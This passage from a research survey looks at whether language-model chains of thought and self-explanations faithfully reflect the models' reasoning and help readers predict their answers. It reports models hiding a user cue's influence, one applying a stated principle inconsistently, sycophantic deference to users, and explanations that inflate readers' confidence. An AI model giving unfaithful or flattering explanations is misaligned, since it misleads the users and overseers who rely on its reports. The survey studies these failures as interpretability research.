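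Testing every step separately also produces many false positives. At the 5% level, about 15 steps in a 300-step chain would appear to have an effect even if none did. Du and colleagues therefore look for lasting changes in the probability over the whole chain. With this method, only 1.8% of the steps in one set of mathematics chains from Qwen3-1.7B had a clear effect. In a geometry problem, two sentences about a possible mistake in the model's work looked equally important. One changed nothing, while the other led to a sign error and raised the probability of the model's final answer from 52% to 94%.

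Resampling takes a lot of computation. The chains in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Generating 100 continuations from each sentence of one such chain takes about 14,400 runs, or roughly 30 million tokens if the average continuation is half as long as the chain. Macar and colleagues consider the method more suitable for later analysis than for monitoring a model as it works.

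### Cheaper estimates

Forcing an answer takes far less compute than finishing the chain, and some recent work has returned to this method. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stop the chain after each sentence, add a phrase that requires an answer, and measure the model's confidence. They find that confidence often jumps at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, and hardly changes after that. One Gemma model reached this point after 13% to 23% of its tokens, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

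They checked the boundary for gpt-oss-20b by altering 20% of the numbers on one side of it. The model kept its answer in 95% of runs when the altered numbers came after the boundary, and in 61% when they came before it and the later text was removed. So the later text affects the answer much less, even though the model often appears to doubt or recheck its answer there.

The boundary is the point where the model can state its answer, which may come well after the step that led to that answer. In the binary example, the model decided to convert to decimal before it could give the right answer. Scalena and colleagues include only chains that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5, so their results don't cover questions the model could answer without reasoning.

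When gpt-oss-20b solved the same mathematics problem several times, any two of its chains that passed the researchers' filters usually shared most of their temporary guesses, with a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Independent chains can therefore go through much the same stages, so reading more of them may add less than a reader would expect from their number.

Other methods avoid resampling. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) fits a causal model to the effects of interventions on parts of a chain. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) treats a model's consistency over repeated runs and its sensitivity to changes in the input as things to predict.

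Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, trained probes to identify important steps from a model's internal values. They counted a step as important if the model could no longer reach the correct answer without it, which is a different test from resampling. The probes were right at least 80% of the time on a set where guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had only the text, scored no more than 60%. The labels came partly from the model's own internal signals, which may have favoured the probes. But Du and colleagues labelled steps by resampling and also found that language models were poor at identifying important steps from the text, especially in chains that led to a correct answer.

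## What people and other models learn from several explanations

Resampling shows how a sentence affects the model that wrote it. One can also judge an explanation by what a reader learns from it. A common test, counterfactual simulatability, measures whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to changed questions.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a reasonable explanation that gave readers the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer a related question. GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca, because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. Anyone who took this to be GPT-4's reasoning would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that it isn't.

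Chen and colleagues define an explanation's precision as how often an observer correctly predicts the model's answers to changed questions that the explanation bears on. For yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%. Chains of thought were not much better than explanations written after the answer. Precision did not correlate with plausibility, so how plausible people find an explanation is a poor guide to whether it will help them predict the model's answers.

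### How much one explanation helps

An observer might predict the model's answer correctly without any explanation, so later studies measure the gain. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, the predictor guesses once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain possible. If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ its accuracy with it, their measure is

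$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0},$$

where NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain.

In one study, researchers asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient with certain symptoms had heart disease. Five language models then predicted each model's answer for a similar case, usually one that differed in at most two features. Qwen3-32B's explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, which is 36% of the possible gain. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%.

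Most of this benefit remained when a different model wrote the explanation. When Mayne and colleagues used an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain for the largest Qwen 3 models fell only from 34.2% to 31.2%, and the drop was similar for the other model families. A model's own explanation therefore gives some extra information about that model, but much of its value may come from describing how any model would typically justify the answer.

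Explanations can also be badly misleading. For 6% to 15% of the explanations from the models Mayne and colleagues examined most closely, all five predictors made a wrong prediction. In one case, a car had to either continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

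*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that explanations from two Qwen models didn't help any of five predictors. After training meant to improve them, the explanations helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones, because they contained confident and often wrong claims about what would change the model's answer. These results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different.

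### Training a model to write a better explanation

Another approach is to try to improve each explanation rather than collect more of them. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a chain of thought when another model can use it to predict the answer to a changed question. In one version, the original prompt contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the changed prompt leaves it out. If the chain leads to a wrong prediction, the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence and then trains on the new text.

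This worked well for cues. Hase and Potts use a score that combines how often the predictor detects a cue's influence when there is one with how often it correctly finds none. For gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the score rose by 31 to 48 percentage points on four datasets. On one of them, the detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with less than 3% false alarms.

Reading many untrained chains would be a poor substitute. If the chains were independent, a reader would need 16 of them to reach the same 87%. At a false-alarm rate of 3% per chain, the chance of at least one false alarm across those 16 would be 39%.

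But the improvement was narrow. It extended to new cues in favour of an answer, but hardly to cues against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. In a second version of the training, a language model wrote varied questions related to the original. Predictions improved by only about two points, and on two of the four datasets this was because the model's answers became easier to predict, even without the chain. Training on cues did not improve predictions on these questions. Hase and Potts sampled 16 chains per question for the second version but scored each one separately, so their results do not show what a predictor could learn from reading several together.

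### Comparing one explanation with several

Chen et al. and Mayne et al. also gave the observer one explanation at a time. Saha et al. argued that sets of proofs make a model easier to interpret, but they report no test with people in the main text of the multiPRover paper.

A fair comparison between one explanation and several would keep the amount of reading equal. One group could read a single 600-word explanation, another four independent explanations of 150 words each, and a third none. All three would predict the model's answers to the same changed questions. The researchers should also tell every group how often the model gave each answer, because otherwise only the group with four explanations would learn something about this from its reading.

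More text does not necessarily help. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations averaging 135 words led to better predictions than chains of thought averaging 722 words. Five of the short explanations would take about as long to read as one chain. Language models made these predictions, so the effect on people could be different.

The result would also depend on which questions the researchers chose. Suppose they changed the question about Emma so that her PIN was wrong. Someone who had read only the PIN proof might expect the answer "false", while someone who had read all three proofs would expect "true". If the model can reach the answer in the other two ways, the second person's prediction is better. But a careful reader could make the same prediction from the premises alone.

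Suppose they deleted P6 and P7, the only rules that lead to the vault. A model that answers "true" about anyone with several listed facts would still answer "true", but readers would expect "false" whether they had seen one proof or three. A set of valid proofs can therefore help people predict a model that uses those proofs, but not one that relies on a shortcut. A good test would need questions of both kinds.

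Independent samples could also reveal that a model answers the same question differently in different runs. This uncertainty caused some of the predictors' errors, and Mayne and colleagues never found it mentioned in a model's explanation. Counting the answers would reveal it too, with much less reading.

### Passing explanations between models

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tested whether models reach the same answer when given another model's chain of thought in place of their own. They used five reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, which asks for clinical values calculated from patient notes. A separate model removed explicit statements of the answer from the chains so that the models reading them could not simply copy it.

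Sharing a chain raised the agreement between models from 25% to as much as 66%. Accuracy rose much less, from an average of about 32% with the models' own chains to at most 40% with a shared one. If two models agree 66% of the time and are right at most 40%, they must agree on a wrong answer in at least 26% of comparisons. A chain from the smallest model reduced the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b from 43% to 24%.

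This experiment measures how a text affects its readers, which Pal and colleagues distinguish from faithfulness. Every other model could find a post-hoc PIN proof persuasive and a faithful account of an odd shortcut unpersuasive.

The most agreement came from chains that Pal and colleagues built from several models' text. Two models propose short continuations, a third selects the one it scores as least surprising, and the process repeats until the chain is complete. The result is a single line of reasoning, even though several models contribute to it. If one model began with Emma's PIN and another with her escort, the merged chain might keep only the PIN, and the reader would not know that the models had differed. The chain also may not show how any of the models would have reasoned alone. Choosing the least surprising continuation tends to remove the peculiarities that would help a reader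 understand a particular model.

Pal and colleagues also asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate four kinds of chain, two of them merged. The raters tended to prefer the chains that produced more agreement between models. One merged version ranked highest overall, but on clarity the other did about as well as the ordinary chains from gpt-oss-20b, which were among the worst rated. The correlation is weak evidence because it is based on only four kinds of chain. The raters also did not use the chains for a task, partly because many lacked the medical knowledge. Their ratings are evidence of plausibility, which Chen and colleagues found to be unrelated to precision.

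### What people gain from visible disagreement

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 participants to read one, two or three AI-generated passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. The participants then answered three questions about the text and rated the AI's abilities.

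People who saw inconsistent passages thought less of the AI but understood the information better. Both effects were larger with two passages than with three. When Lee and colleagues estimated the results for AI systems of different accuracy, two passages generally improved comprehension, while three reduced it. This suggests that a second passage can make people read more carefully, but further passages may soon become a burden.

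The study is only indirect evidence about explanations. The passages contained facts about Nobel laureates rather than accounts of the AI's reasoning, and understanding a passage is different from being able to predict the system that wrote it. The ratings do not show whether people with a lower opinion of the AI would rely on it less. The groups also read different amounts of text, since each passage could be up to 180 words long.

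Disagreement is often too rare to justify much extra reading. If a model is right 90% of the time and there is only one likely wrong answer, two independent answers will disagree 18% of the time. If each passage is 180 words, someone who always reads a second one will read about 1,000 extra words for each disagreement. In a preliminary study of 60 pairs of ChatGPT responses, Lee and colleagues found that the most common difference was in wording alone. If readers saw a count of the final answers first, they could open the full texts only when the answers differed.

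### False assurance

Emma's three proofs all support the same answer, so a reader who sees them together finds no disagreement and may simply become more confident. Some of that confidence is justified. If the records of her PIN, fingerprint and escort are each correct 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is correct is 99.9%. A reader who trusts the rules then has better grounds to believe that Emma may enter. But the additional proofs are no reason to trust the model's next answer, because the model might have reached this one by a shortcut.

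Even one explanation can raise people's confidence much more than their understanding. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to changed yes-or-no questions. With an explanation, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 questions, the increase in accuracy could be due to chance.

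The participants' comments help explain the difference. Explanations were useful when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the changed question. At other times, a convincing but irrelevant detail led people away from a correct guess. One participant read that mail carriers' work is less dangerous than some other jobs and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Language models that made the same kind of prediction improved by about 15 to 31 percentage points on average, depending on the model. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Results from automated predictors, including those of Mayne and colleagues, may therefore overstate how much people learn. Hong and Roth showed people only one explanation at a time, so we don't know whether showing three valid-looking arguments would widen the gap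 between people's confidence and their accuracy.

Readers can often learn more from a model's answer to a related question than from another explanation of its original answer. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures are visible only when one compares a model's responses to related prompts. For instance, a model that defers to its users may give a sensible-looking answer each time, and the problem appears only when users with different opinions ask the same question. GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures looked reasonable until the researchers swapped the men and women. Further explanations of its original choice might have repeated the same principle, but the swap showed that the model did not apply it consistently.
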